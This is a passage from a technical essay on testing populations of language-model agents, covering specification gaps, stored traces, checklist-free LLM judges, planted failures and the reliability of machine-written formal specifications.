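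The objection is correct, but a mistake in describing variety usually does less harm than a mistake in describing failure. A poor description of variety fills the archive with near-copies and loses some interesting runs, while a falsifier whose failure formula omits market freezes may never report one. A tester can also keep several archives with different descriptions, or reserve part of the testing budget for random runs, which need no description.

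### More requirements and stored traces

The simplest remedy is to write more requirements. Peltomäki and Porres mention earlier work that ran several searches in parallel, each on a different requirement for a self-driving car. Separate searches avoid masking but have to share the search budget. For a market, one search could look for crashes, another for freezes and a third for fraud.

A specification only helps find failures that someone has thought of. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares the ideas that different language models generate and finds that their variety differs independently of their quality. A tester who scored a group of agents on average quality could therefore miss a large loss of variety. Adding a variety requirement to the specification would fix this, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

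When someone notices a new kind of failure, the tester can check traces from earlier runs against the new requirement with almost no extra work. In Rehm's fishery, for example, the groups of Mistral agents kept the lake healthy while most of their members dropped out. A tester who had stored each agent's catch and savings could find those dropouts without running the simulation again.

A stored trace helps only if it contains the right measurements. A log of fish stocks alone would not show who starved. The earlier search also determines which runs are in storage. The *WolfSociety* score cannot count a crash without a rumor as a collapse, so a falsifier guided by that score may have left few such crashes in storage for a tester who later decides they matter. It therefore makes sense to store random runs alongside the guided ones, and to record more than the current requirement needs.

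### Judges without a checklist

A language model could also read traces and report anything that looks wrong. If it used a fixed checklist, it would miss failures that the checklist leaves out. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarizes one such list, drawn from more than 1,600 annotated traces of agent teams. The list has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. It would be a useful starting point for a team of coding agents, but price spirals and bank runs don't fit its categories well.

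*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) instead uses free-text descriptions of what went wrong in each run. It converts them into numbers and calculates the Vendi Score, roughly the number of truly different items in a collection. The study uses this score to compare tasks, but a falsifier could use it to reward variety in the failures rather than in the inputs.

Counting groups of failures is a less reliable measure of variety. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorts each model's errors into groups and finds that models with higher error rates have more groups (correlation 0.864). The paper presents this as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But a larger set of errors would tend to contain more groups anyway, so a tester should compare equal numbers of failures, as the Vendi Score study does.

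A judge that reads only one agent's messages may also miss a collective failure such as the booksellers' price spiral. The judge needs population-level measurements, which means deciding again what to measure.

### Planting failures

None of these remedies measures how much the specification still misses. To estimate that, someone who did not write the specification can plant failures it does not name and see which ones are caught by the whole process, including the archive and any judge. In a simulated market, a colleague might make the agents refuse to trade with one member, or have two programs raise each other's prices. If the process catches 5 of 20 such failures, its true catch rate for failures of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so it probably misses at least half of them.

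The test is only as good as the planted failures, and somebody has to think of those too. A partial solution is to use real ones. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested specifications on wrong programs. For one of their two benchmarks, they combined 1,618 faulty programs that people had submitted with 969 that a model had written. For agent populations, a tester could replay known incidents, such as the Amazon spiral, with the details changed. Whoever writes the specification should not see the planted failures in advance, because it is easy to write a requirement for a failure one already knows about.

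### Machine-written specifications

Testers could use many more specifications if language models could write them reliably, but a machine-written formula can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that sorts a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The fishery requirement that communities could meet by expelling members had a similar gap.

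Dai and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs in specifications for small programming tasks. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs and rejected the outputs of every faulty program they tried. The table shows the share of correct specifications from using a model's answers directly, choosing the most common meaning among 30 answers, and using their own method.

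| Model and benchmark | Direct | Most common | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, HumanEval+ | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, LiveCodeBench | 9% | 26% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning, HumanEval+ | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning, LiveCodeBench | 28% | 58% | 64% |

Voting often fails because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In one task, the correct output is the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The most common specification in 30 attempts allowed −1 even when such a position existed. It received eight votes, while the correct specification received five.

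The method in the last column has the model write the specification separately in two formal languages, designed so that the same formula takes a different shape in each. It accepts a result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This makes it harder for the model to repeat an error in both versions, but the method accepted a specification for only about 30% of tasks on HumanEval+ and 9% on LiveCodeBench.

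These models are small, and larger ones would probably do better. But Dai and colleagues also cite a study of contracts written by GPT-5. Among contracts that never rejected the reference program's correct behavior, only 39.5% caught every planted fault.

Amster and colleagues test whether a model can detect such errors. Their tool, claimcheck, has one model translate the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. A model that sees both at once may interpret the specification to match the request.

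The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. About a third were harmless rewrites, so a judge could not succeed just by spotting edits. The score averages the share of faithful specifications the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% to 84% when it saw the request and the specification together, and 88% to 93% as the judge in claimcheck. Showing the judge the formal text along with the translation lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

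The advantage shrinks with better judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single step, and when given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors, it did about as well as a two-step version. The test is also fairly easy in places, because many of the wrong specifications state the opposite of the request. All of them are short, and none use STL or describe a population.

The same separation might help a judge that reads traces. One model could describe what happened in a run without being given the requirement, and another could compare that description with what the tester wanted. A judge that is told the run passed a test on fish stocks may be less likely to report that agents starved.

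Even a perfect translator could not resolve a request that has two meanings. Dai and colleagues found a task that did not cover the empty word. Eight of ten specifications in one formal language treated that case one way, while all ten in the other treated it the opposite way. Most of the model's direct answers agreed with each other, so voting would have hidden the ambiguity. For a service that has to "recover" after an overload, a similar disagreement could reveal that nobody has decided which baseline goodput must return to, a decision only the person who wrote the requirement can make.
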